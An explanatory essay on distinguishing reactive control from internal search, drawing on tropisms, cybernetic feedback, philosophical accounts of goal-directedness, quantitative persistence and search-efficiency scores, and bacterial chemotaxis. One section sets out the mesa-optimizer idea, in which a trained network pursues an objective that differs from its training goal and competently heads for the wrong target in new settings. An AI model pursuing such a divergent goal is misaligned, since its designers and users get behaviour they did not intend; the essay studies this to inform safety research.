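# Telling reactive control from internal optimization: criteria from biology and their use on neural networks

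## Tropisms, feedback control and inner optimizers

Reactive control and internal optimization can both produce useful behaviour. A system under reactive control chooses each action by a fixed rule, based on its current input and any stored state, without internally comparing alternative actions. A system that optimizes internally generates possible actions or plans, scores them against an objective, and acts on the result. A moth flying to a lamp is a standard example of reactive control, while a rat finding its way out of a maze looks more like internal optimization. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) draws much the same contrast between a hardwired instinct and an achievement that seems to need memory, learning and inference.

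Biologists have argued for more than a century about where to draw the line between such cases, and AI researchers now ask a similar question about trained neural networks. The difficulty is the same in both fields, because the outcome alone does not show how a moth, a rat or a network reached it.

### Loeb, Jennings and the forced movement

A tropism is an oriented response that a stimulus directly forces. Botanists used the word for plants bending toward light. The physiologist Jacques Loeb extended it to animals' movement toward or away from a stimulus, which biologists now prefer to call taxis, and built a general theory of animal behaviour on it.

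*Forced Movements, Tropisms, and Animal Conduct* (Loeb, 1918) explains an insect's turn toward a lamp by the symmetry of its body. When light comes from the left, more of it reaches the left eye, and photochemical reactions run faster there. This difference passes through the brain to the muscles, and those that turn the body left become tenser. The next impulse to walk is equal on both sides, but because the muscles are unequally tense, the insect turns. Once both eyes receive the same light, the tension evens out and the insect walks straight at the lamp, though nothing inside it represents the lamp as a destination.

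Loeb put 50 to 100 brown-tail moth caterpillars, just out of hibernation and unfed, into a test tube pointing at a window. They crawled to the window end, and when he turned the tube around, they crawled to the other end, which now faced the window. He called them "slaves of the light". To test whether they were simply seeking bright places, Loeb arranged the tube with its far half in direct sun and its window half in shade. The caterpillars crawled out of the sun and into the shade, heads still toward the window. This is the movement expected of animals that turn until both eyes are equally lit, but not of animals that seek bright places.

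Some of his other evidence came from light-seeking insects, which walk in circles toward the uncovered eye when the other is painted black. The physiologist Garrey left the paint on robber flies for two or three days, long enough for the covered eye to adapt to darkness, and then cracked it off. The flies began circling the other way, toward the newly uncovered and more sensitive eye, and some kept it up for an hour or more. Neither habit nor avoidance of the paint explains the reversal, since habit would have kept them circling in the old direction and the paint was gone.

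The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings observed that single-celled organisms orient themselves less directly than a compass needle does. A swimming cell that meets an irritant backs off, turns and sets out in a new direction, repeating this until some direction brings no further irritation. Jennings called this trial and error. Loeb objected that a "selection of random movements" could not be expressed in the language of physics and would never lead to exact measurement.

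Jennings accepted that some stimuli force a reaction, but he argued that most do not. He found that an electric current reverses the beat of a cell's cilia (the hairs it swims with) on the side facing the negative electrode, whether or not this helps the cell. In a strong current, the long, slender *Spirostomum* finds no position where the stimulation stops, and it keeps squirming.

Jennings's most striking case, from 1906, was *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped cell that anchors itself to bits of algae. Under repeated irritation it bends away, then changes the beat of its cilia, then contracts, and finally lets go and swims off. Biologists came to disbelieve the report after a failed replication in the 1960s, which had used a related species that swims away when only slightly disturbed. Dexter, Prabakaran and Gunawardena (2019), in *A Complex Hierarchy of Avoidance Behaviors in a Single-Cell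 Eukaryote*, repeated the test on *S. roeseli*. Jennings's red dye rarely provoked a response in their experiments, so they used pulses of plastic beads in a solution containing sodium azide. All 44 cells that detached had contracted first. Of the 44 that showed both a contraction and one of the milder responses, 40 gave the milder one first. Few cells went through the whole sequence, and Jennings had not addressed this variability.

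Jennings was right that *Stentor* responds differently to similar stimulation, which a theory in which the stimulus alone fixes the movement cannot explain. Dexter and colleagues speak of decision-making, but they also found that after each contraction the chance of detaching was about one half, however many contractions had gone before. A rough ordering of responses with a random choice, at about even odds, near the end would produce such data, and that is still reactive control. The cell tries responses by performing them one after another, and nothing in the experiment indicates that it compares contracting with detaching before it does either.

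### The thermostat and the torpedo

Engineers arrived at purpose by another route. A thermostat holds a room at a set point, say 20 degrees. It measures the temperature, compares the reading with the set point, and switches the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. The quantity that matters is the error,

e = r − y,

where r is the set point and y the measured temperature. The heating changes the room, the changed room changes the reading, and the new reading changes the heating. This is feedback, and it is negative because the action works against the error. In positive feedback the returning signal adds to the original one and corrects nothing.

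*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) used this loop to define teleological behaviour. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The paper calls behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to some other object. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, and they reserved "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by the error, which made the word synonymous with control by negative feedback.

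On that definition, feedback is enough for purpose. A target-seeking torpedo has a purpose of its own, but a clock does not, because its movement heads for no final condition, and neither does a gun, because it can be fired at random as easily as at a target. The definition also solves an old problem with purpose, that a future state seems to cause a present one, because the error that drives the behavior exists in the present.

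Rosenblueth and colleagues class the tropisms of single cells as non-predictive feedback behaviour, in contrast to a cat that runs toward where the mouse is going to be. Loeb's caterpillar fits the same description, because the difference in light between its eyes is an error and turning reduces it. Loeb held that the study of animals becomes scientific only to the extent that it drops the question of purpose, and he offered this mechanism as the way to drop it. Twenty-five years later, Rosenblueth and colleagues used the same kind of mechanism to define purpose. The two sides could agree on every fact about the caterpillar and still disagree about whether its behaviour is purposeful.

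Feedback does not explain all the behaviour that people want to call goal-directed. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for signals from the frog to correct the strike on the way. The 1943 paper classifies such strikes as purposeful behaviour without feedback, yet also holds that all purposeful behaviour needs feedback. Okasha raises a harder case, a salmon swimming towards a home stream that has dried up. Its swimming has a goal, but there is no stream to send back signals. Ernst Nagel, a philosopher of science, kept the engineering approach and emphasized persistence (getting back on course after a disturbance) and plasticity (reaching the same end from different starting points). The biologist Ernst Mayr thought feedback only made goal-directed processes more precise, and located the goal in an evolved program inside the organism.

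### What "cognitive" and "goal-directed" mean in biology

Basal cognition, a research programme named at a workshop in Austria in 2018, is a modern descendant of Jennings's side of the old dispute. In *Reframing cognition* (2021), Pamela Lyon and colleagues propose studying cognition as biologists study other functions, by starting with simple organisms and working up. This requires a definition that does not presuppose a brain. In *Basal cognition* (2023), Lyon and Cheng define cognition as the senses and other information-processing mechanisms that let an organism become familiar with its surroundings, tell what in them is good or bad for it, and deal with them to its advantage. These mechanisms serve the needs on which the organism's existence depends, above all survival, growth and reproduction.

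The programme breaks this function into a toolkit of capacities that researchers can study one at a time. *Reframing cognition* lists sensing, memory, valence (treating things as good or bad), learning, decision making and communication. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, adopt the definition as "phyletically neutral", meaning it favours no branch of the tree of life.

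Critics have doubted nearly every part of basal cognition research. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) collects their main objections. What researchers call learning in a slime mould may resemble learning in a rat only on the surface. The same feedback equations can describe a bacterium and a mammal without the two being related in the way that matters. And anyone who thinks cognition requires mental states with a particular kind of content will find talk of bacterial cognition absurd from the start. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims think sweeping scepticism is premature, and they expect the comparative work to become routine without overturning cognitive science.

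The definition is too broad to distinguish the moth from the rat. Lyon and Cheng accept that it makes all life cognitive, including bacteria. The toolkit is more useful because an organism can have some of its capacities and lack others, and an experimenter can test for each separately.

The word "goal-directed" causes more confusion than "cognitive", because biologists use it in three ways. Okasha separates them:

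- In the mid-century debate between Mayr, Nagel and others, a process is goal-directed if it has an endpoint that it reliably reaches despite disturbances. Migration counts, and so do the regulation of body temperature and the growth of a tadpole into a frog.
- In the study of animal minds, behaviour is goal-directed only if it results from a mental representation of the goal, something like a desire combined with something like a belief.
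- In evolutionary biology, researchers treat the whole organism as if it were a rational agent pursuing survival and reproduction, and explain its traits as means to that end. They may say, for instance, that a female rat kills malformed young because she does not want to waste resources on them.

An insect flying to light is goal-directed in Mayr and Nagel's sense, but researchers who study animal minds treat it as a standard example of behaviour that is not goal-directed. Two people can therefore disagree over whether a moth has a goal while agreeing on everything else about moths. A further dispute is whether any of these attributions states a fact or is only a convenient way of talking.

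Okasha also discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright that bears on machines. Plankton rise and sink over the course of a day. Experiments with artificial light show that the movement tracks light intensity, and in Wright's terms its goal is to keep that intensity roughly constant. Natural selection probably favoured the movement for some other benefit correlated with light, such as safety from predators, so what an organism steers by can differ from what selection rewarded.

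### Neural networks and policies

A neural network is a large mathematical function built out of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ produces

a = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the w's are its weights, b is a constant, and f might be as plain as "replace negative numbers with zero". The result a is the unit's activation, and it serves as input to later units. Activations change with every new input. The weights normally stay as they are once training is over.

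To train a neural network, programmers choose an objective, such as few mistakes in labelling pictures or a high score in a game, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve on it. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, estimates which small change to each weight would help, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. In reinforcement learning, the network takes actions, and the objective is the reward those actions produce.

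A network that controls something, such as a robot arm or a character in a maze, has a policy, which is the mapping from what the network observes and remembers to what it does. Moths and rats have policies in this sense too. Describing a policy doesn't specify how the system computes it. A network's weights might encode many rules such as "in this sort of situation, turn left", or a procedure that goes through possible routes and picks one.

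### Optimized, or optimizing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) proposes calling a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function that it represents explicitly.

The search space is the set of candidates, which can be possible outputs, plans, strategies or whole policies. A thermostat has a set point but no search space, because it responds directly to the error without evaluating alternatives. *Stentor* has a repertoire of responses, but it performs them rather than searching through them internally, as the definition requires.

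The objective function is a rule that scores each candidate so that the system can rank them. A route planner might score routes by length. Loeb's caterpillar turns until its eyes are equally lit, and it never ranks possible paths.

Explicit representation means that the scoring rule is part of the system's machinery and that the search uses it. This condition excludes systems whose behaviour merely scores well by an observer's standard. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The optimizer was the person who looked through possible designs for one that would hold water. They also regard most image classifiers as optimized systems that are not optimizers, because training optimized them for low error but they run no search when they label a picture.

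The definition is therefore deliberately based on the algorithm inside the system and not on its outward behaviour, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues deliberately excluded internal organization. It also leaves borderline cases, because it does not specify how much internal comparison counts as a search.

Gradient descent is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches through possible weights for ones that do well on the training objective. If the network it produces also runs a search, there are two optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they give as the opposite of "meta". A mesa-optimizer, also called an inner optimizer, is the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it.

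The two optimizers can have different objectives. The programmers specify the base objective, whereas training produces the mesa-objective, which can be any scoring rule that led to good results during training. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but produced human brains that pursue other goals, sometimes including not having children. They offer the comparison only as an illustration and expect it to fail under close scrutiny.

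"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so the objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" score the same, and training cannot distinguish them. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an inner optimizer whose objective is to reach red things will use the skill it acquired in training to plan a route past the doors to the red objects.

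A reactive agent that simply turned toward red, as the caterpillar turns toward light, would also miss the doors, but it would probably get stuck at the first unfamiliar arrangement of walls. The inner optimizer works out its actions anew from its own objective, so it can remain competent in situations that training never covered, even when the objective is wrong. This is the main reason the difference matters for safety. The argument assumes that internal search is enough to give a system a coherent objective, and Hubinger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

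## Reaching the same end from different starts and by different means

Falcons, kidneys and homing torpedoes work by very different mechanisms, but people readily describe all of them as pursuing a goal. After cyberneticians defined purpose by feedback, several philosophers looked for what the behaviour of such systems has in common. Gerd Sommerhoff (1950) required a goal-directed system to modify its behaviour to suit its target, and R. B. Braithwaite (1953) required it to move toward the goal under varied circumstances. Ernest Nagel built on these ideas in what he called the system-property view, which treats having a goal as a fact about a system's present organization. On this view, a missile assembled by accident could have a goal just as a designed one does.

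Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, states the view in terms of persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it corrects its course after disturbances within some range, and plastic if it reaches the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. A falcon is persistent because it adjusts its flight when its prey moves, and plastic because it heads for the prey from anywhere in a field. These definitions are attractive because they mention only causes and outcomes, so they could explain goals without presupposing any.

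### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if someone flicks it partway up the side, it comes back. By the definitions above, it is persistent and plastic, but hardly anyone would say it has a goal. Philosophers call this problem overbreadth.

Nagel responded with a further condition on how the system compensates. *Evolutionary trends and goal directedness* (McShea, 2023) describes it as requiring that persistence and plasticity come from an independent mechanism, such as the governor that holds an engine to a steady speed. It is usually called the orthogonality condition, because the quantities involved must be able to vary independently. The governor ties the engine's speed to a particular fuel supply, which physics alone does not do. The marble's quantities cannot vary independently, because its position in the bowl already fixes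 the force that pulls it back.

McShea objects that a governor obeys natural laws just as a marble does, and that no principled line separates lawlike processes from the rest. This is fair, but orthogonality can also be read as a practical test of whether the control mechanism can be disconnected while the rest of the system keeps working. An engineer can disconnect a governor and the engine will still run, though less steadily, but nobody can remove the marble's tendency to return to the bottom without changing the marble, the bowl or gravity. Light-seeking insects such as the moth also pass the test. When experimenters painted over one eye of such an insect, it kept walking but steered in circles. Orthogonality therefore separates the moth from the marble, but not from the rat.

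In McShea's own theory, guidance comes from a field that surrounds the system. A sea turtle uses the earth's magnetic field to find the beach where it hatched, and without that field its brain would have no information about where the beach lies. A food gradient guides a bacterium in the same way, so the theory does not help distinguish a reactive system from one that plans.

### Goals that are absent, missed or impossible

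A knight looking for the Holy Grail has a goal, but if there is no Grail, no signal from it can correct his course. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this case in 1959 against definitions based on feedback, and the salmon whose home stream has dried up poses the same problem. Criteria based on persistence and plasticity don't require a signal from the goal, but they do require success, because observers attribute a goal to a system after watching it reach the same outcome repeatedly. The knight never reaches his. Douglas Ehring (1984) raised a similar objection about impossible goals. Nagel required that a system be able to adjust itself into some combination of states that achieves the goal, and no such combination exists for an impossible goal.

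Scheffler also described a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Its crouching fits the goal of catching a bird as well as the goal of catching a mouse. The fact that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared doesn't show that it was waiting for one, because it would also have gone for a bowl of cream, which it was not waiting for.

Tugby points out that philosophers have had much the same argument about dispositions, such as a glass's fragility or a wire's being live. A simple analysis holds that a wire is live if current would flow when a conductor touched it. C. B. Martin imagined a device that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until then, but the analysis wrongly implies that it is not, because no current would flow. Similarly, the cat's owner might be ready to offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared, so that the cat would never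 chase the mouse it had been waiting for.

One repair is to require the cat's internal state to stay the same during the imagined test. This deals with the salmon, which changes what the cat wants, but not with outside interference. Shadows, for example, might disorient a hunting bird without changing its goal. The analysis would also credit Ehring's bird of prey, which systematically wounds its victims without killing them, with the goal of wounding. Adding "unless something interferes" makes the analysis trivial if interference means whatever prevents the outcome.

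Tugby does not claim to prove that every such analysis must fail. He suggests treating goal-directedness as a real property, a "power", that explains what a system would do in various circumstances and exists whether or not the system ever succeeds. He admits it is unclear whether this covers impossible goals. Some philosophers instead hold that an internal representation determines the goal. This works for the knight but, as Tugby notes, is hard to apply literally to simple systems. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, count an agent as pursuing a goal if it acts to achieve it, even if it cannot succeed. This definition allows for impossible goals but does not determine which goal the agent has.

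These objections weaken a definition more than an experiment. The example of the owner with the salmon shows that having a goal is not equivalent to a list of facts about what a system would do, but such facts can still be good evidence of a goal. The crouching cat is a more serious problem for experimenters, because the maze agent that has only ever seen red doors is ambiguous in the same way. A researcher has to devise a test in which the candidate goals call for different actions, and the result is evidence only about the candidates that the test distinguished.

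### Scoring persistence

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set the search for a definition aside and measured the two properties. They treat persistence as a bias toward the goal beyond what chance would produce:

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the total number of moves, and G is the number that bring the system closer to the goal. R is the probability that a system moving at random in the same place would make such a move. Subtracting R removes the contribution of luck, and dividing by 1 − R rescales the result so that a system that always moves closer scores 1. Random movement scores about 0.

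Suppose a bacterium in a narrow channel can go only up or down a food gradient, so that R = 0.5, and 520 of its 1,000 moves are good. Then

P = (0.52 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.04.

Rearranging the formula gives G/N = P + (1 − P)R, so a system that aimed one move in twenty-five at the goal and made the rest at random would also score 0.04.

R depends on the surroundings. On a square grid, a piece in the same row as the goal and away from the edges has one good move out of four, so R = 0.25. A piece diagonal to the goal has two, so R = 0.5. At an edge, with one good move out of three, R = 0.33. In a corner, every available move may be good. R is then 1 and P is undefined, because a system with no bad moves available cannot show a preference. Lee and McShea therefore calculate P separately for regions where conditions are roughly the same.

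The formula has no term for disturbance. Lee and McShea reason that a disturbance simply leaves the system somewhere new, and that persistence is the system's tendency to head for the goal from there. This makes persistence much easier to measure, but researchers still have to disturb a system to learn how it responds to disturbance.

### Scoring plasticity

The plasticity score reflects how much farther a system travels when it starts farther away:

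Q = 1/S

To find S, a researcher groups the system's journeys by starting distance and takes the median path length in each group. S is the slope of the line that best fits these medians when plotted against starting distance. A system that always goes straight to the goal adds one unit of path for each extra unit of starting distance, so S = 1 and Q = 1. If each extra unit of distance adds two units of path, S = 2 and Q = 0.5. Lee and McShea use medians because a path cannot be shorter than the starting distance but can be far longer, and a few very long journeys would distort a mean.

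One score can be high while the other is low. Someone who zigzags toward the goal, gaining a little with almost every step, has high persistence and low plasticity. Someone who mostly moves at random but occasionally dashes straight for the goal has low persistence and may have high plasticity. Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and has at least two components.

### A bacterium and a fingertip

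Lee and McShea applied the scores to recordings of *Escherichia coli* swimming in a channel with a steady gradient of a chemical that attracts it. The bacterium alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and its straight runs are longer when the concentration is rising. They noted each cell's position every half second and divided the channel into bands. In one typical band, 13,309 of 25,583 moves were good, which gives P = 0.04, and most other bands gave similar values.

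A bias this weak takes a lot of data to detect. A fair coin gives 520 or more heads in 1,000 tosses roughly one time in ten, so the thousand moves in the worked example would not be enough to distinguish the bacterium from a random swimmer, but more than 25,000 moves per band are enough.

To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea chose an arbitrary line across the channel as the goal. One choice gave S = 1.401 and Q = 0.714, and another, farther up the gradient, gave S = 1.994 and Q = 0.502. These values may be too high, because the calculation includes only cells that reached the line while the camera was following them. Long, meandering journeys were the most likely to be excluded, especially among cells that started far away. Lee and McShea acknowledge this selection but doubt that it biases the slope.

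Their other subject was a person who touched a metal plate with one finger to find a heat source hidden beneath it. The finger started at the centre of a 17-by-9 grid and moved along its lines. The subject repeated the task 40 times with the source in different places and, on average, began to feel the heat about four grid units from the source. Persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48 within that range, and between 0.09 and 0.26 from there out to 12 units. Plasticity was only 0.176, since each extra unit of starting distance added more than five steps to the path.

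The person was thus more persistent than the bacterium and much less plastic. Lee and McShea do not treat this as a comparison of species, because the two tasks had so little in common. The person's low plasticity probably reflects time spent searching before there was any heat to feel. Part of the persistence outside that range came from the person's habit of turning back from the edges of the plate toward unexplored areas, which the calculation of R did not account for.

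Lee and McShea warn that no value of P or Q marks the point at which a system becomes goal-directed, though they leave open that someone may eventually find a threshold, perhaps in some combination of the two. Their method also requires the researcher to choose the goal and know where it is. The scores therefore measure how well behaviour fits a proposed goal, but a researcher cannot identify the goal from them alone.

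### Different means to the same end

A thermostat brings a room to 20 degrees from 10 or from 15, but it turns on the same heater in both cases. It is plastic in Lee and McShea's sense, although it uses only one means. Tugby's definition covers both different starting positions and different causal paths, and the distinction between them is easy to miss.

Flexible means are central to a criterion from the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence by the ability to reach a fixed goal in various ways. Levin and Resnik adopt it and treat intelligence as a matter of degree. They list plasticity separately from several kinds of flexibility:

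- Diversity is having more than one way to reach the goal. An animal may cool itself by sweating, by panting or by sitting in the shade.
- Ingenuity is using different methods in different circumstances, as when a bird builds its nest from pine needles or grass, depending on what is available.
- Novelty is using a method the agent has never tried before. Levin and Resnik's example is a bird trapped in an airport that nests on a steel beam.

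Levin and Resnik require only persistence and plasticity for the lowest degree of intelligence, so a thermostat qualifies but a lump of granite does not. This lower limit is no stricter than that of the system-property view. The flexibility of means that James emphasized in his definition matters only at higher degrees.

A better test of flexible means is to block the usual route and see whether the system reaches the same end by another. Experimenters have done something like this with newts, whose kidney tubules normally form from several cells. When the cells are abnormally large, a single cell can bend around itself to make the tubule. A different mechanism then produces the same structure, but this does not show that the tissue compared alternatives first.

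### How much better than blind search?

Chis-Ciure and Levin turn James's criterion into a number. Their search efficiency is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_agent is the average cost to the organism of reaching its goal and τ_blind is the average cost of getting there by a random walk. The cost can be time, energy or anything else that both walks spend. An organism that does no better than chance has K = 0. If it reaches the goal at a hundredth of the cost of blind wandering, K = 2. The random walker must face the same possible moves, obstacles and costs as the organism, or the comparison is unfair.

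Their simpler example is the amoeba *Dictyostelium*, which crawls toward a chemical signal. It takes about 100 seconds to cover 100 micrometres, ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin use measurements of how fast undirected amoebae spread out to estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. That is 150 to 200 times as long, so K is about 2.2. A different standard formula for the random walk would halve the estimated time but lower K by only 0.3, because K is logarithmic.

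The planarian, a flatworm that can regrow its head, scores far higher. In water containing barium chloride, most worms lose their heads within three days, and by day 37 they have grown new ones that tolerate the barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts are expressed at different levels in these new heads than in normal ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that tolerance requires changing just ten of them, which gives about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. If 100,000 stem cells each tried one new combination every 30 hours, testing them all would take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worms took 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, which makes K about 21.

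Chis-Ciure and Levin call this baseline conservative, but they also warn that K is only as reliable as the random baseline behind it. The planarian figure in effect assumes that a blind search must go through the whole space. If a million different combinations would work, a random search would succeed about a million times sooner and K would fall to 15. It is also doubtful that random search is the relevant alternative. If barium disturbs a cell's voltage and the disturbance directly switches on genes that counteract it, ordinary feedback would give the worm the same high K. Despite the name "search efficiency", a high K does not show that an organism searches, because K compares only the resources used to reach the goal.

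### The digger wasp

The best-known story about an animal that cannot change its means is about the digger wasp *Sphex*. She paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside as if to check it, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again. In 1963 the engineer Dean Wooldridge wrote that a wasp had once repeated this forty times in a row. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for decades.

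Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced it back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre did report forty repetitions, but he also described another colony of the same species whose wasps soon dragged the cricket straight in. Wooldridge's likely source was a popular biology book of 1931, which gives a contrary American result in the same paragraph as Fabre's. Wooldridge left it out. Later researchers continued to get varied results:

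| Researcher | Wasps | What happened when the prey was moved |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, first colony | One wasp repeated the check 40 times |
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, second colony | The first wasp stopped checking after two or three trials, and its neighbours sooner or later did too |
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, around 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | She stopped after four to seven repetitions on different days |
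| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Wasps repeated the check up to 20 times, then stopped |
| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Wasps stopped after three or four repetitions at most |
| Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 broke out, 5 gave up looking for the prey and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

The repeated visit is also less pointless than the story suggests. Brockmann thought it helped keep prey from getting stuck in the entrance. Teschner saw that some wasps turn around inside the burrow and come out head first, ready to seize the prey, so a wasp that skips the visit has to learn another way to turn. One of Teschner's wasps, nesting on a steep slope, lost her caterpillar six times as she turned to grab it. On the seventh attempt, she dragged it above the hole and held it back with her legs while she turned.

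How goal-directed a wasp stuck in the loop appears depends on which goal the observer chooses. If the goal is to have the cricket at the entrance, she is highly persistent, since she returns it there from wherever the experimenter puts it. If the goal is to have it inside the burrow, she fails in all forty attempts. Escaping from the loop does not prove that a wasp plans. She would also escape eventually if her urge to check weakened slightly after each repetition, which requires no comparison of alternatives. The wasp on the slope is harder to explain this way, but one observation cannot distinguish a new plan from a lucky variation.

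Fabre's forty repetitions came from a single wasp. In Brockmann's larger sample, about half the wasps kept repeating the routine and the rest broke out of it. Similarly, a conclusion drawn from one neural network in one maze may not hold for other networks or mazes.

### A maze policy with perfect scores

Lee and McShea suggest using their scores to compare successive generations of robots, and the procedure can also be applied to a network that moves through a maze. A researcher picks a candidate goal, starts the network from many squares, and records whether each move brings it closer to that goal. Counting the available moves at each square gives R, and comparing path lengths with starting distances gives S. The researcher can also push the network off its route and score the moves that follow.

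Distance has to be measured in steps along the corridors. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin, 2022) gives the example of a dog that must first move away from an object behind a fence in order to reach it. If distance were measured in a straight line, the first part of the detour would count as a series of bad moves, and the dog would score lower for its foresight.

A perfect score requires little internal machinery. In a maze of 100 squares with a reward on one of them, a programmer can mark every square with its distance from the reward in steps. For each of the other 99 squares, the programmer then lists one move that leads to a square with a lower number. At each step, the agent just looks up its current square in the list and makes the move written there.

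Every move this agent makes is good, so G = N and

P = (1 − R) / (1 − R) = 1

wherever P is defined. Its paths are as short as possible, so S = 1 and Q = 1. If someone pushes it onto another square, that square has its own entry and the agent carries on from there. It also does well on search efficiency. In a straight corridor with the agent at the closed end and the reward 100 steps away, a random walker needs 10,000 moves on average. The agent needs 100, which gives K = 2, nearly the amoeba's score. Yet it never compares two moves. The programmer did all the searching beforehand, and training could leave a network with the equivalent of such a list in its weights.

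Changing the maze shows that the agent is following a list. If the researcher moves the reward, the agent still goes to the old square, so it scores perfectly on reaching that square but worse on reaching the reward. If a new wall blocks the route, the agent keeps walking into it. A longer list of 9,900 entries could cover every position of the reward, but a list could not cover every arrangement of walls. A 10-by-10 grid has 180 places where a wall might stand, which allows about 10⁵⁴ layouts, far too many to store one by one. A network that reliably solves new layouts must therefore have learned something more general, but this need not be search. For example, a walker who keeps one hand on the wall will pass through every corridor of a maze that has no loops, without comparing routes.

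A high P over enough moves rules out aimless wandering. A high Q from scattered starting points also rules out a fixed sequence of moves that doesn't depend on position. Neither score can distinguish a stored list from a feedback rule or an internal search, because all three can produce identical moves. A low score does not rule out planning either. The person with a finger on the metal plate could plan, and sometimes moved deliberately to cover new ground, but had a plasticity of only 0.176.

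## Memory and internal state

Measures of how well an agent reaches its goal leave open what happens inside it. Memory is a criterion about the inside: a system goes beyond a simple reflex if its response depends on its past as well as on the present stimulus. A memoryless system applies a fixed function to what it observes at time t:

actionₜ = f(oₜ).

A system with memory also has an internal state s, which each new observation updates:

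sₜ = g(sₜ₋₁, oₜ), actionₜ = f(sₜ).

To test for memory, an experimenter presents the same stimulus after two different histories. If the responses reliably differ, something has kept a trace of the past. A tired muscle also responds differently because of its past, so to count as memory, the trace should carry information that the system uses. A system with memory can still be under reactive control, because the state can be a single number and f can be a fixed rule.

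### How a bacterium detects a gradient

*E. coli* lengthens its runs when the concentration of food is rising, so it has to detect the rise, which is difficult for such a small cell. A typical run lasts about a second, and the tumble after it lasts about a tenth of a second.

In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) calculated what a cell would need to compare the attractant concentrations at its two ends. In a gentle gradient that bacteria readily follow, those concentrations differ by one part in 10,000. At a concentration of one micromolar, only about 60 attractant molecules would be near each end, and that number would fluctuate by about √60, or eight. This random variation would be more than a thousand times larger than the difference between the two ends.

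They therefore tested whether cells compare concentrations over time instead. They used *Salmonella typhimurium*, a relative of *E. coli*, and a device that changed the concentration of the attractant serine in about 0.2 seconds. After mixing, the concentration was the same everywhere, so a cell that compared the concentrations at its two ends would detect no difference and swim normally.

When serine jumped from zero to 0.76 millimolar, the cells swam unusually smoothly, and after some increases the effect lasted up to five minutes. When it fell from 1 to 0.24 millimolar, they tumbled frequently, then recovered within 12 seconds. Mixing without a change in concentration had no effect, and cells kept at steady concentrations between 0 and 1 millimolar swam normally. Two observers who did not know which change the cells had undergone identified it correctly in all 15 trials. The present concentration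 could not explain the behaviour, so the cells must have retained something about the earlier one.

Memory makes the measurement much easier. A cell that swims at 30 micrometres per second and remembers for a minute compares conditions at points about 2 millimetres apart, roughly a thousand times its own length, so it needs to detect a difference of only one part in ten.

Following a gradient does not always require memory. Swimming *Salmonella* uses memory, but bacteria that crawl on surfaces can instead compare concentrations along their bodies, according to *Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients to direct chemotaxis on surfaces*. An observer who saw only that both kinds of cell reached the food could not tell which had used memory.

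### Methylation as a memory

The bacterium's memory is chemical. Receptors on its surface control an enzyme, CheA, whose activity makes the cell tumble. When attractant binds to the receptors, this activity drops almost at once and the cell keeps running. Two other enzymes then adjust the receptors more slowly. CheR adds methyl groups, small chemical tags that raise the activity, and CheB removes them.

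In the model used by Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010), in *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion in Environments Varying in Space and Time*, CheR acts only on inactive receptors and CheB only on active ones. Let a be the fraction of receptors that are active and m the average methylation level. If CheR adds methyl groups at the rate k_R(1 − a) and CheB removes them at the rate k_B·a, then

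dm/dt = k_R(1 − a) − k_B·a = k(a₀ − a),

where k = k_R + k_B and a₀ = k_R/(k_R + k_B). Neither k nor a₀ depends on how much attractant is in the water.

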